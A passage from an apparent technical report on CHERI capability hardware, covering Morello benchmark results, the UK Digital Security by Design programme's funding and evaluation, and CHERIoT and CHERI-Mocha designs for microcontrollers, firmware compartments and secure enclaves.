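Morello's handling of stores, the instructions that write to memory, could also be improved. Some pages of memory are not allowed to hold capabilities, so Morello has to check whether the value being stored has a tag. CheriBSD relies on this check to revoke pointers to freed memory. The N1 had no efficient way to make a store depend on the value being stored, so Morello pauses until the value is ready. Newer Arm processors handle a similar check for another security feature, which suggests that this delay is avoidable. The N1's store queue was also too small, because a pair of capabilities takes up two places in it instead of the one needed for a pair of ordinary pointers.

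For the last row, the researchers compiled programs without capabilities but padded each pointer to 128 bits, so that the program's data would take up about as much memory as it does under CHERI. Wider pointers fill the caches faster, and the researchers consider this the main unavoidable source of slowdown in CHERI processors. On this basis they project a slowdown of 2 to 3% for a well-optimised production processor. If they are right, about nine tenths of Morello's 28% slowdown came from its rushed design and immature compilers.

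The 5.7% result is more reliable than the projection because it comes from programs that used real capabilities. The padded programs performed no CHERI checks and still saved some values, such as the registers that functions store on the stack, at the old width. The projection also covers only protection such as bounds checking and excludes the overhead of revoking pointers to freed memory. Several SPECint programs are missing from the average because they didn't run unmodified or gave misleading comparisons. I think 2 to 3% is a plausible target for average programs, but nobody has yet shown it on a finished chip.

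### What independent researchers measured

Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, ran 20 workloads on a real Morello chip, including 17 from the newer SPEC CPU2017 suite. They also used hybrid mode as the baseline. Their results vary far more than an average of 28% would suggest:

| Program | Pure-capability mode | Benchmark mode |
|---|---|---|
| QuickJS (runs JavaScript) | +166% | No result |
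| xalancbmk (converts XML documents) | +104% | +45% |
| omnetpp (simulates a network) | +87% | +74% |
| SQLite (database) | +61% | +55% |
| leela (plays Go) | +23% | +14% |
| LLaMA.cpp (runs a language model) | +1.3% | +1.2% |
| lbm (simulates fluid flow) | −8% | −8% |

The number of pointers a program uses explains much of the difference. In pure-capability mode, roughly 81% of xalancbmk's reads from memory loaded a capability, compared with 0.2% for LLaMA.cpp. A language model consists mostly of long arrays of numbers, which the program reads in order and CHERI doesn't enlarge. However, this test ran on Morello's CPU cores, and AI companies do most such work on GPUs.

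The projected slowdown of 2 to 3% is harder to reconcile with SQLite, which was still 55% slower in benchmark mode, even though that mode avoids the branch-prediction problem. Some of that slowdown comes from Morello's slow stores. In the SPECint tests, the two fixes for stores removed about 60% of the slowdown that remained in benchmark mode. If they helped SQLite equally, it would still be about 21% slower. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that some programs will slow down well more than average even on a better chip.

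Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) found that many basic operations took the same time in both modes, while calls into shared libraries were much slower with capabilities, which is consistent with the branch-prediction problem. *Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* (2024) attributed only a 0.78% loss in the Nginx web server's throughput to pure-capability mode, in a test that used a single worker process and empty files.

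In October 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues published measurements of database systems, comparing pure-capability programs with ordinary Arm programs on Morello:

| Database | Lines of code | Lines added / removed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 / 33 | 5% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 / 9 | 53% in memory, 48% on disk |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 / 3 | Within measurement error |
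| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 / 10 | Negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Not given | Ran only simple queries |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | Not ported | None measured |

The researchers summarise CHERI's performance overhead as 20 to 60%, but of the four databases they could fully test, only LevelDB falls in that range. LevelDB keeps recent writes in a structure full of pointers, so CHERI affects it more than most. Memory use also rose by up to 66%, most of all in Redis and LevelDB.

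The two SQLite results differ, probably because of how they were measured. Sun and colleagues ran SQLite's own speed test, a rapid series of varied queries. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a Python test program to count completed transactions in a simulated business. This second setup probably spent much of its time outside SQLite's pointer-heavy code, which would hide the slowdown. A buyer would need to test their own workload, since results can vary this much even for the same program.

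Meignan--Masson and colleagues also tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a lower-overhead form of protection already included in chips on sale. MTE gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 labels and checks that the pointer used to access it has the same label. It slowed most of the databases by 10% or less on a commercial server. But neighbouring objects can have the same label by chance, and MTE caught only 89% of out-of-bounds accesses in their tests, whereas CHERI caught all. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually get past MTE.

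All of these measurements come from one processor design. In *Implementing CHERI in gem5* (November 2026), Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues wrote that CHERI's effect on performance "remains understudied", which they attributed to the lack of a simulator that models a processor's internal workings in detail. Without one, engineers who want to know how much a larger cache would help have to build it on an FPGA, as the Morello team did.

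Schmitz and colleagues built gem5-CHERI, a version of the widely used gem5 simulator that models CHERI processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set. It boots CheriBSD and lets engineers change the size of the caches or the way the processor fetches tags. It gave the same results as an existing emulator on 313 CheriBSD tests and 25,180 security test cases. These tests show that it applies CHERI's rules correctly, but not that its timing matches a real chip. It simulates only one core, and the team reports no slowdown figures of its own.

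### How much code had to change

Most large programs needed few changes. Bauereiss and colleagues report that developers changed 0.18% of the lines in the FreeBSD kernel and 0.04% in the programs and libraries that come with it. One engineer ported a desktop environment of six million lines in three months and changed fewer than 1,800 of them, or less than 0.03%.

The changes tend to involve code that treats a pointer as a plain number. A C program may store a pointer in a 64-bit integer and convert it back later. Under CHERI this loses the pointer's bounds and tag, so the programmer has to use an integer type that can hold a whole capability. DuckDB's code relied in five places on a pointer being eight bytes long. Redis used a pointer to one piece of text to overwrite the pieces stored after it, which worked on ordinary processors because the pieces were adjacent in memory. CHERI treats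 this as an out-of-bounds write.

Memory allocators take more thought to port. SQLite's allocator keeps its own records immediately before each block it hands out. Setting tight bounds around the block would protect those records, but the allocator would then need a separate capability to reach them. Meignan--Masson and colleagues chose to leave the bounds loose and change less code, so a bug in their version could still corrupt the records. A port with few changed lines can therefore have weaker protection.

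These counts also come mostly from ports that succeeded. Sun and colleagues compiled an old version of the GCC compiler and a vehicle-scheduling program called mcf, but both stopped with a CHERI exception when run. Such a failure can reveal a real bug. Watson, Clarke and colleagues had found that mcf relied on behaviour the C language doesn't define, and left it out of their results partly because the fix was unofficial.

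Libraries can delay or prevent a port even when the program itself needs little work. A pure-capability program can't link to ordinary libraries, so developers have to recompile every library it uses. Meignan--Masson and colleagues gave up on MySQL because they found no pure-capability version of OpenSSL, which MySQL depends on for encryption. They also couldn't get C++ exceptions to work in their pure-capability programs. The databases they tested don't use exceptions, but other C++ software often uses them to handle errors.

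## What Digital Security by Design achieved and why adoption moved to small chips

The government paid for Morello as a step towards putting CHERI in everyday products. When Digital Security by Design ended in 2025, it had met most of its numerical targets, but nobody was selling a CHERI chip and the plan to get CHERI into phones had stalled. The companies now closest to selling CHERI chips make microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors that control things like sensors and factory equipment.

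### Where the money went

The government announced the programme in January 2019 with £70 million and expected industry to contribute at least £117 million. Just over half of the public money went to the team that built Morello, according to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025).

| Strand | Public funding | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype hardware | £37.5 million | Morello, led by Arm with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh |
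| Academic research | £9.6 million | Nine university-led projects |
| Software | £8.2 million | 20 projects, including ten short ones for small firms |
| Social science | £3.6 million | A research hub on why companies do or don't adopt secure hardware |
| Demonstrators | £11.8 million | Six trials in industries such as online retail, utilities and cars |
| Technology Access Programme | £1.8 million | Boards and support for 51 companies |

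In 2023 the programme also paid lowRISC, a non-profit chip designer, to build two cheaper test boards called Sonata and Symphony. The boards did more for adoption than most of the original plan.

The programme later received another £13.5 million of public money, which is consistent with DSIT's total of over £80 million. The evaluation, which counts related spending more widely, puts the contribution from other parts of government at £30 million, half of it through the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

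### Results against the targets

The consultancy RSM UK wrote the evaluation for UKRI and completed it in July 2025.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Private co-investment by 2025 | £117 million | £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| Research degrees | 30 PhDs and MPhils | 23 PhDs and 31 master's degrees |
| Companies rating the board favourably | 200 | Missed |
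| Private research and development spending by 2027 | £800 million | £238 million so far, with £190 million more forecast |

Some of these successes are less clear than they look. Companies pledged only £4.4 million of the £238 million to projects that the programme funded. Arm and a few others spent £102 million on top of the funded work, mostly on Morello. The remaining £132 million is "aligned" investment, which companies spent on their own related work and which UKRI believes the programme encouraged. Without it, the total would be about £107 million, slightly below the target. But the aligned figure could be too low, because some companies that had invested heavily did not disclose how much.

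The job count comes from UKRI's own records, and the evaluators could not tell how many of the jobs would not have existed without the programme. The number of degrees can't be compared directly with the target, which did not include ordinary master's degrees.

Fewer than 200 companies took part in the programme. The evaluators report that 80% of respondents to a survey in the winter of 2022 to 2023 rated the Morello board favourably for use in future products, but the survey had only 14 respondents, six of which were businesses.

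Digital Security by Design's projects produced 209 publications and 31 pieces of software, though nobody had turned the software into a commercial product. One university project found a security flaw in servers made by Supermicro, which then issued a patch.

The promised benefits in the business case also included fewer working days lost to cyberattacks. No CHERI product was on the market in July 2025, so the evaluators could not measure any effect on attacks, exports or national productivity.

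### What the interviews can support

The evaluators interviewed 25 people for the final report, including 21 who had received money from the programme and two outside experts. They used no comparison group because they and UKRI had agreed that there were too few projects to form one. They also thought it unlikely that rejected applicants would have gone on to develop similar hardware.

The evaluators used contribution analysis. They listed the steps by which the programme was supposed to reach its goals, such as training developers and building commercial demand, and then looked for evidence that each step had happened.

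Interviews with participants are good evidence about whether the tools worked and what slowed a project down. They are weaker evidence about CHERI's prospects, since several interviewees were applying for more money to work on it. They also can't show what Arm, Microsoft or Google would have done without the programme. Cambridge and Arm had been working together since 2014, so some development would probably have continued. Morello itself more plausibly depended on public money, since Bauereiss and colleagues argue that a company would struggle to justify such a test commercially.

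The evaluation is least reliable on how much CHERI protects. It puts the share of known memory safety vulnerabilities that CHERI mitigates at 70% in one place, and the share of those in the historical record at 100% in another. The 100% figure comes from UKRI's own summary of the programme's results. The Microsoft researchers' estimate comes close to 70% only when CHERI is combined with other measures.

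### Why the phone route stalled

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a reference design, a standard design that other companies use as the basis for their chips. If a major mobile operating system then supported it, CHERI would reach a huge market. UKRI's evaluators concluded that this was unlikely in the medium term, even though Morello had shown that the technology works.

CHERI is hard to add to phones partly because their processors are already crowded and carefully tuned to save power, and each new version takes a long time to design. RSM UK's *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research* (2024), a study for DSIT, points out that CHERI would have to compete for space with features that customers ask for. Many consumers worry about cyber security, but few will pay extra for it.

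The evaluators also describe the work of updating phone software as prohibitive, even though they report that developers who moved software to CHERI changed less than 0.1% of the code. That figure leaves out most of the work. A phone company would need to recompile and retest its whole operating system, and app developers would have to do the same with their own code. Even if only 0.04% of the lines changed, a system of 100 million lines would need 40,000 changes, and engineers would first have to find where to make them.

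Nobody is likely to do this work unless a major phone or software company demands it. Apple, Google and Microsoft all know about CHERI, so awareness isn't the obstacle. People the evaluators consulted said Arm was not actively commercialising CHERI and had reportedly postponed it in its product plans. Arm said it was still interested and was designing its own compartment technology to be compatible with CHERI's.

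Morello, a research board, broke the deadlock between chip makers and software companies only for researchers. The deadlock continues in the phone market because the board gives phone companies no commercial reason to move first.

### Memory tagging, the phone makers' alternative

Phone makers have instead adopted memory tagging, the label-matching protection that Arm sells as its Memory Tagging Extension. The pointer carries its label in spare address bits, so it doesn't need to be wider.

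Suppose the 16-byte buffer at address 4096 has label 5, and the password right after it, at 4112, has label 9. A program that reads past the end of the buffer is using a pointer with label 5, so the processor detects the mismatch at 4112. If the password also had label 5, the read would succeed. With 16 possible labels assigned at random, the two labels match one time in 16.

The check should therefore catch about 94% of such reads, close to the 89% that Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured for out-of-bounds accesses. An attacker who can retry after every crash, with new random labels each time, has a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts, whereas under CHERI the same read fails every time.

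| | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer size on a 64-bit machine | 64 bits | 128 bits plus a tag |
| Access outside a buffer | Usually caught | Always caught, if software set the bounds correctly |
| Use of freed memory | Usually caught, if the allocator changes the label | Blocked, if the system carries out revocation |
| Forged pointer | Works if the label matches | Does not work |
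| Compartments | No | Yes |
| Changes to existing programs | Few or none | Recompilation and some edits |

An attacker who learns a label can also put it into a forged pointer, because the label is just part of the number. Faily notes that CHERI, unlike earlier approaches, does not rely on secrets or probability.

Even so, I think memory tagging is a reasonable choice for a phone maker, because it catches most errors without making programs' data larger. It also makes CHERI harder to sell, since a company that already has tagging would gain less from switching.

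### What fifteen defence teams found

The most detailed account of adopting CHERI comes from a 12-month trial by Dstl. It received 29 proposals and gave Morello boards and funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. They adapted software such as drone flight controls, a smart camera and a vehicle monitoring system. Faily analysed the teams' final reports and identified six kinds of obstacle:

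- **Dependencies:** One team could not install a Python package because it relied on two common numerical libraries that nobody had adapted to CheriBSD.
- **Scarce knowledge:** Instructions were out of date or scattered across several sites. At one programme meeting, participants found that they had no shared definition of a compartment.
- **Missing tools:** When code crashed inside a compartment, the debugger did not show which line was responsible. One team was reduced to adding print statements.
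- **Old assumptions in code:** A widely used build tool checks the size of a pointer to tell 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones, and CHERI's 128-bit pointers confused it.
- **Performance:** One communications framework at times handled 35% less traffic. The teams could not tell how much of this came from CHERI and how much from Morello's design.
- **Instability:** Boards reset themselves, start-up times were unpredictable and some drivers crashed the operating system.

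Many of these problems come from an experimental board and a young operating system, so better products could fix them. Companies in the Technology Access Programme had similar trouble with documentation. The first group rated Morello's documents 5.9 out of 10 on average, and the third group rated them 8. However, the third group had only four companies, and some in the fifth still found the instructions unclear.

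The defence teams also found advantages. One library of about 217,000 lines needed changes to only 39 lines, plus ten lines of build settings. CHERI's tools exposed memory errors that would otherwise have been hard to find. One team argued that companies should test their code on Morello even if the finished product will use an ordinary chip.

Faily also warns that careless use of CHERI could create new weaknesses. Compartments may leak information through objects they share, and badly managed compartments can gradually use up memory. The compiler's default settings trade some protection for compatibility. When tools are unstable, a developer may mistake a security check for a bug and work around it.

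The trial is better evidence of the effort of adoption than of the security gained, because the teams mainly checked that their software still worked and did only a few improvised tests for out-of-bounds access. The results also depend on one researcher's reading of the reports, which commercial restrictions prevented him from quoting.

Certification may be a longer-lasting obstacle for some buyers. Aircraft software needs documented requirements, designs and test plans, and CHERI relies on open-source components that lack them. Safety engineers also need to plan for traps, since a drone may crash if its flight software stops mid-flight.

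### Why small devices come first

Embedded devices, which have a computer built in for a particular job, avoid much of the cost that put off phone makers. RSM UK judged them the most likely early market because their processors are simpler and cheaper to design. Companies can start from free, open designs based on the RISC-V instruction set. A new device may have little old software to convert, and an industrial controller can stay in service long enough that avoiding security updates saves a significant amount of money.

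Other industries have reasons to want CHERI but move more slowly. Telecoms companies own expensive equipment that they seldom replace, and car makers have long supply chains and face different rules in each market. Defence is more promising because the government is the main customer and can write security requirements into its contracts.

The move to small chips began outside Digital Security by Design. In September 2022 Microsoft announced CHERIoT, an adaptation of CHERI to a microcontroller, which it had developed without the programme's money. The programme then paid lowRISC to put the design on test boards called Sonata. These cost around £340 each, so many more companies could afford to experiment with them than with Morello. The last group in the Technology Access Programme used Sonata, and all seven companies had ideas for continuing the work.

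UKRI's evaluators treat the change of direction as evidence that the programme was flexible, and I agree. But the most promising route to market came from a company's own research, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

Companies may not buy CHERI hardware even if it is cheap. RSM UK found that engineers and security specialists knew about CHERI, but the senior managers who decide what to buy mostly did not. It recommended that the government ask for memory safety when buying equipment and explain which technologies qualify. People interviewed for the later evaluation doubted that the government could require CHERI by name, but thought CHERI would do well under a general standard for memory safety. The two studies are not independent, because RSM UK wrote both and the evaluation draws on the earlier study for its list of barriers.

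### Public money after 2025

In May 2025, DSIT promised up to £3 million for companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a partner to help find their first customers. It also planned to train engineers in memory safety. Two larger competitions followed, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. One, advertised that month, offered up to £10 million for devices, and the other offered up to £12 million for tools and software.

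The government announced the winners on 14 November 2025 (lowRISC, *UKRI*, 2025). It spent almost £15 million on devices, more than it had first offered, and £6.1 million on tools and software, about half of what it had offered. That balance is a little surprising, given how many of the defence teams' problems were with software.

According to UKRI's descriptions of the three device projects, EnSilica is developing a microcontroller for vehicles and industrial automation. SCI Semiconductor, a company founded to sell CHERIoT chips, is building a faster processor with a small AI accelerator from Google and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. lowRISC is preparing a CHERI version of a 64-bit processor core that can run Linux.

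The software projects address several of the obstacles that Faily identified:

- SCI Semiconductor is making tools that check C and C++ code for CHERI, along with full support for the Rust language.
- The University of Manchester is writing an operating system for small devices that divides software into compartments.
- Capabilities Limited, a Cambridge spin-out, is preparing CheriBSD's security features for the mainstream version of FreeBSD.
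- The University of Birmingham is improving CHERI support in Zephyr, an operating system for embedded devices.
- Sensor IT is building a secure gateway for older industrial control equipment.

The device projects must finish by 31 March 2028. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, their contracts let the government stop paying, with three months' notice, after a review due by March 2026.

More funding followed in July 2026, when UKRI (2026) announced a £7.7 million grant for a centre to help move CHERI from research to commercial use, with applications due by 17 September. On 8 December, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab, which lowRISC will run. The lab is part of an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme and will help British companies develop technology that better withstands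 cyberattacks. That aim is broader than CHERI, so not all of the £18 million can be counted as CHERI funding.

### Which CHERI chips are on sale

SCI Semiconductor has made the most visible progress. When it launched an early access programme for its ICENI microcontrollers, it told customers to expect silicon in 2025, but the first chips arrived a little late. In March 2026, a co-founder showed one in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) and called it the first CHERIoT implementation in silicon.

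By September SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and had raised another £5 million from investors, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept* (2026). SCI's government contracts were worth £7.7 million, almost four times its orders, so it still depended heavily on public money. The company designs and packages the chips in Britain and has them made in Germany. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI microcontrollers and processors.

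Orders show that customers want the ICENI chip, but not that they have received it. The chip is therefore well past the announcement stage, but the evidence doesn't show that any buyer can get it off the shelf.

Codasip announced a CHERI processor in October 2023, which the evaluators call the first commercial implementation. But Codasip supplies processor designs, which another company has to turn into chips. In July 2025, the evaluators noted that the processor was not yet available to buy. The CHERI Alliance, the trade association that promotes CHERI, says one of the winners of the 2025 competitions is using Codasip's technology.

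| Company | Product | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| SCI Semiconductor | ICENI microcontroller | First chips made and orders taken by September 2026 |
| Codasip | CHERI processor designs | One funded project is using its technology |
| Secqai | CHERI chips | In July 2025, evaluators expected products by early 2026 |
| EnSilica | Microcontroller for vehicles and industry | In development, with a deadline of March 2028 |
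| lowRISC | Sonata test board | On sale, but it imitates a CHERIoT chip on an FPGA |
| Arm | Morello | Research prototype |

Morello is the only server-class chip in the table, and Arm never intended it as a commercial product. A company that wanted CHERI in an AI server in the next few years would therefore have to start with the small processors that manage the machine, leaving the main processor and accelerators unchanged.

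## CHERI in firmware and roots of trust

The small processors that start and manage a server often have little hardware to separate one part of their code from another. Two CHERI designs address this. CHERIoT is for microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, and CHERI-Mocha is for secure enclaves, the isolated processors that handle keys and other sensitive tasks inside larger chips.

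### The CHERIoT core

Microsoft built the first CHERIoT core by modifying Ibex, a small open-source processor core that lowRISC maintains. SCI Semiconductor's ICENI chips use the modified core, according to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025), which announced the first stable version of the specification.

Larger processors have a memory management unit that gives each program its own address space, and many microcontrollers have a simpler protection unit. CHERIoT has neither, so only capabilities stop one piece of code from accessing another's memory, as *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

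CHERIoT also has its own hardware for dealing with freed memory. Every eight bytes of the heap have a revocation bit, and the allocator sets the bits for a buffer when a program frees it. Each time the processor loads a capability from memory, it checks the bit for the start of the capability's bounds and clears the capability's tag if the bit is set. A pointer to freed memory is therefore unusable as soon as a program loads it, whereas on CheriBSD the pointer may work until the sweep reaches it.

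A separate circuit sweeps memory in the background so that the allocator can reuse freed memory. Sweeping one megabyte takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a 250 MHz chip. The allocator also fills freed memory with zeros, which prevents leaks of old heap data that CHERI's checks don't stop.

Two extra permissions help when code from different suppliers has to share data. With one, a caller can pass a pointer that gives the recipient read-only access to the data and to anything reached through pointers in that data. With the other, the caller can stop the recipient from keeping the pointer after the call ends.

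### How the operating system divides firmware

CHERIoT RTOS is a small operating system that the same group designed alongside the core. A developer divides the firmware into compartments when building it, and the set doesn't change while the device runs. Each compartment has its own code, data and import table. The table holds capabilities for everything external that the compartment may use at start-up, such as functions in other compartments and device control registers.

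On an ordinary microcontroller, software operates a device by writing to a fixed address, and any code can turn that address into a pointer. On CHERIoT, a plain number has no capability tag and can't be used as a pointer, so a compartment can operate a device only if it has a capability for that device.

Four components make this division work, and a flaw in any of them is more serious than a flaw elsewhere:

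| Component | Job | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | Creates every compartment's first capabilities at start-up | Anything, but a routine erases it before the device starts normal work |
| Switcher | Moves control between compartments | Read and alter the registers and stacks of running code, or halt the device |
| Allocator | Hands out and revokes heap memory | Read and alter data on the heap, or refuse requests |
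| Scheduler | Decides which task runs next | Stop tasks from running |

After start-up, no component can access all of memory. The most privileged component, the switcher, has only about 355 instructions, few enough for a person to check line by line.

For example, to send an encrypted message, an application gives the switcher a sealed capability for the encryption compartment. Only the switcher can unseal this capability. The switcher saves the return address where neither compartment can reach it, clears the registers that don't carry arguments, wipes the part of the stack that the encryption compartment will use and jumps to the approved entry point. An empty call of this kind takes 209 clock cycles on average, against six for an ordinary function call. Each new compartment adds only 83 bytes of memory. Designers can therefore use many compartments, provided the code doesn't cross between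 them too often.

Amar and colleagues also ported existing C code to the system, including the 60,000-line reference software for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the standard security chip that many servers use for attestation. The TPM software needed a patch of fewer than ten lines to run on this type of processor, and one annotation to isolate it from the code that handles its input and output. The FreeRTOS network code ran unmodified, but the team wrote 1,700 lines around it so that it could restart safely and serve compartments that don't trust each other.

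### A flaw in a packet parser

A "ping of death" is a malformed network message that crashes the machine receiving it. A management chip could have this kind of bug if its network code copies each packet into a buffer without checking the length. The same chip might also hold a signing key and be able to install new firmware.

On a microcontroller with no memory protection, a packet longer than its buffer overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can take over the program, then read the key and forge reports, or write altered firmware to flash storage, where it survives a restart.

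If the chip has CHERI but all its firmware is in one compartment, the first write past the buffer traps. The attacker gets nothing, but the program stops and the whole device may have to restart.

With compartments, the device can recover without a full restart:

1. The processor blocks the write before it changes any memory, and the switcher takes over.
2. The switcher runs an error handler that the developers wrote for the network compartment.
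3. The handler blocks new calls into the compartment and removes any tasks that are already inside.
4. It frees the compartment's heap memory and resets its variables from a clean copy.
5. The compartment starts accepting calls again.

Amar and colleagues planted a ping-of-death bug in a demonstration device. The device had 13 compartments, used 243 kilobytes of memory and ran at 33 MHz. When they triggered the bug, the network code restarted in 0.27 seconds. The application needed another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server, mainly because the slow processor had no hardware to speed up encryption. An attacker can still keep the device offline by repeatedly sending the packet that triggers the bug, which the researchers accept as a limit of any design that recovers by restarting.

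Compartments help less if the flaw doesn't cause a trap. For example, an update parser might accept an old firmware version with known security holes. If the parser's compartment can write to flash, an attacker can install that version without breaking any of CHERI's rules. A safer design would put the signature check, the version check and the flash access in a second, smaller compartment, which would reject a bad update even if the attacker controlled the parser. The designer has to choose this split, and CHERI then enforces it.

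### Reading device access from the build

CHERIoT's linker, which joins separately compiled code into one firmware image, also writes a machine-readable JSON report listing what each compartment imports and exports. An entry for a device gives the starting address and length of its control registers, and whether the compartment may read or write them.

The auditor then writes rules in a policy language called Rego, and a tool checks the report against them. *CHERIoT Audit* (Chisnall, 2025) gives rules that allow only the scheduler to access the processor's timer and only the encryption compartment to send data over TCP, the internet's main transport protocol. An auditor can also ask open questions, such as which network connections are permitted. In one example, this query returns two results. The clock-setting compartment may contact a public time server, and one application may contact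 a named website.

The auditor in the first section wanted to know how much power a server drew. If the board's power meter ran CHERIoT firmware, the auditor could require that only the metering compartment can access the sensor and that only the attestation compartment can use the signing key, without needing the source code of every component. Two organisations that both supply code could also each check the firmware against their own policy and sign it only if it passes. Amar and colleagues were thinking of requirements such as regulation, but the same arrangement could suit two governments that both have to accept a device.

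The audit can also expose some malicious changes by suppliers. In 2024, an attacker who had gained the trust of a compression library's maintainers inserted a backdoor into it, aimed at the remote-login software on Linux servers. A compression library has no reason to use the network, and on CHERIoT the audit report would show if a new version requested network access. A backdoor that stayed inside the compression library's compartment could not alter the encryption library's memory.

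The report shows what a compartment can reach, but not what it does with that access. A metering compartment with a legitimate right to read the sensor can still send a false number, so someone has to inspect its code. The report also shows only the access compartments have at start-up, and they can later pass capabilities to each other. The auditor also has to know that the report matches the firmware on the chip. Attestation can help by giving the fingerprint of the running image, but the auditor still needs to have built that image or watched a trustworthy build of it.

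### What CHERIoT costs

Many small processors already have physical memory protection (PMP), which lets trusted code set access rules for a limited number of memory regions. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) compares the circuit area of PMP with that of CHERIoT. Engineers measure circuit area in gate equivalents, each of which is the area of one simple logic gate.

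| Core | Size in thousands of gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 57 | |
| Ibex with PMP (16 regions) | 81 | 42% |
| Ibex with CHERIoT | 90 | 57% |

CHERIoT makes the core 11% larger than conventional physical memory protection (PMP) does. Amar and colleagues put the difference at about 4.5%, so the figure probably depends on the core's configuration. Most of the additional area comes from the registers, which double in size to hold capabilities. PMP can isolate a few large regions of memory, but it can't set bounds on each buffer.

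The core is a small part of a finished chip. Riedel and colleagues studied Earl Grey, the standalone chip design from OpenTitan, lowRISC's open-source root of trust. Encryption circuits and other security hardware take up 63% of its logic. With the plain Ibex core, the chip has about 2,061,000 gates of logic, so CHERIoT's extra 33,000 would add 1.6%. Memory takes up about as much space as the logic, so the increase is 0.8% of the whole chip. Widening the memory to store tags brings the total increase to around 1%, compared with 0.6% for PMP.

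Those percentages are estimates for a chip that nobody has laid out in full. They also leave out the lockstep used in Earl Grey's real core, in which two copies of the core run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Duplicating all of CHERIoT's extra logic would bring the added area to a little under 2%. Even so, size is unlikely to be a serious objection to CHERI in a root of trust.

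The loss of speed is a bigger drawback. On CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, Amar and colleagues measured a 20.65% slowdown compared with the same type of core without CHERI. About eight percentage points came from checking for freed memory as capabilities load, and another eight came from a deliberately narrow memory connection, which needs two reads to fetch one capability. A chip maker could widen the connection and accept a larger chip, but this may be unnecessary for a root of trust that spends most of its time waiting for requests.

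### The Sonata board

The Sonata board runs the CHERIoT version of Ibex on its FPGA and has connections for the sensors and displays that embedded devices use. A USB cable supplies power, loads new designs and carries text to and from the board. Electronic Design's *Sonata* notes that the platform includes the full circuit design, firmware and software, so a company can change the processor as well as the program.

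At a 2024 hackathon, participants had to protect a secret by moving the code that used it into its own compartment. CHERIoT Platform's *Sonata quick start* (2024) reports that one newcomer to CHERIoT finished the exercise in less time than it took to unpack the board. That is encouraging, but dividing a real product's firmware into compartments would take far longer, judging by the 1,700 lines around the FreeRTOS network code.

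Sonata has no root of trust. lowRISC (2023) planned to include one in the larger Symphony system, which put a CHERIoT core beside an unmodified OpenTitan. In that design, the code that checks start-up firmware still runs on OpenTitan's conventional core, and CHERI protects only the applications on the CHERIoT core.

### Checking the circuit

The proof about Morello covered its instruction set, but not whether the circuit follows it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) examines the circuit of a CHERIoT core and proves that it reads and writes memory as the specification requires, for programs of any length.

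The team found around 30 bugs in the process. Four broke monotonicity, so a program might have been able to give itself access to memory it should not reach. An auditor who checked only the firmware and its linker report would have missed these, because that check depends on the processor enforcing the rules. The team also checked the ordinary Ibex core and found one bug in its PMP.

Ploix and colleagues' main method is k-induction. A computer checks whether any run of, say, five consecutive processor states that obey a rule can be followed by a sixth that breaks it. If none can, and the rule holds in the processor's first five states, it always holds. But the search also includes states that the real processor can never reach. Each time one of these causes a false alarm, an engineer has to work out why it is impossible and prove a smaller fact that excludes it. They found nearly all of these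 facts by hand.

### CHERI-Mocha, an enclave that runs Linux

CHERIoT suits a chip that does a few fixed jobs. A secure enclave may have to run an operating system that needs virtual memory, which CHERIoT doesn't support. lowRISC is designing CHERI-Mocha for such enclaves in its government-funded COSMIC project, with Capabilities Limited as its main partner.

The processor is CVA6-CHERI, a 64-bit core based on an open-source design. It follows the CHERI extension that RISC-V's standards body is preparing, so software written for it should also run on other companies' chips that adopt the standard. lowRISC is adding parts from OpenTitan around the core, including read-only memory for the first start-up code, a source of random numbers for making keys, and a circuit that checks the integrity of the start-up firmware. The enclave starts without help from the surrounding chip and exchanges messages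 with it through a mailbox.

CHERI covers only part of this system. The block diagram in *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) shows tags on the connection between the processor and its memory, but not on the separate connection to the mailbox, timers and other devices. Software can still use capabilities to control which code reaches each device, but the devices do not handle capabilities.

lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave* also promises two CVA6-CHERI cores in lockstep. If a disturbance makes one core skip an instruction, the two results differ and the chip can raise an alarm. This makes some physical attacks harder, and CHERI on its own would not detect them.

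| Stage | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.0.1 | March 2026 | The processor, memory and essential parts, running simple test programs |
| Version 0.1.0 | Planned for June 2026, now out | More OpenTitan parts and a version of Linux for CHERI |
| First release candidate | Planned for December 2026 | Initial approval of the design and its testing |
| End of project | March 2028 | Lockstep, further verification, speed improvements and documentation |

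Version 0.1.0 boots Linux to a command prompt on an FPGA board. lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI* says that Linux drivers are still limited, so developers must use simpler test code to operate much of the hardware. It does not list the lockstep pair among the new hardware.

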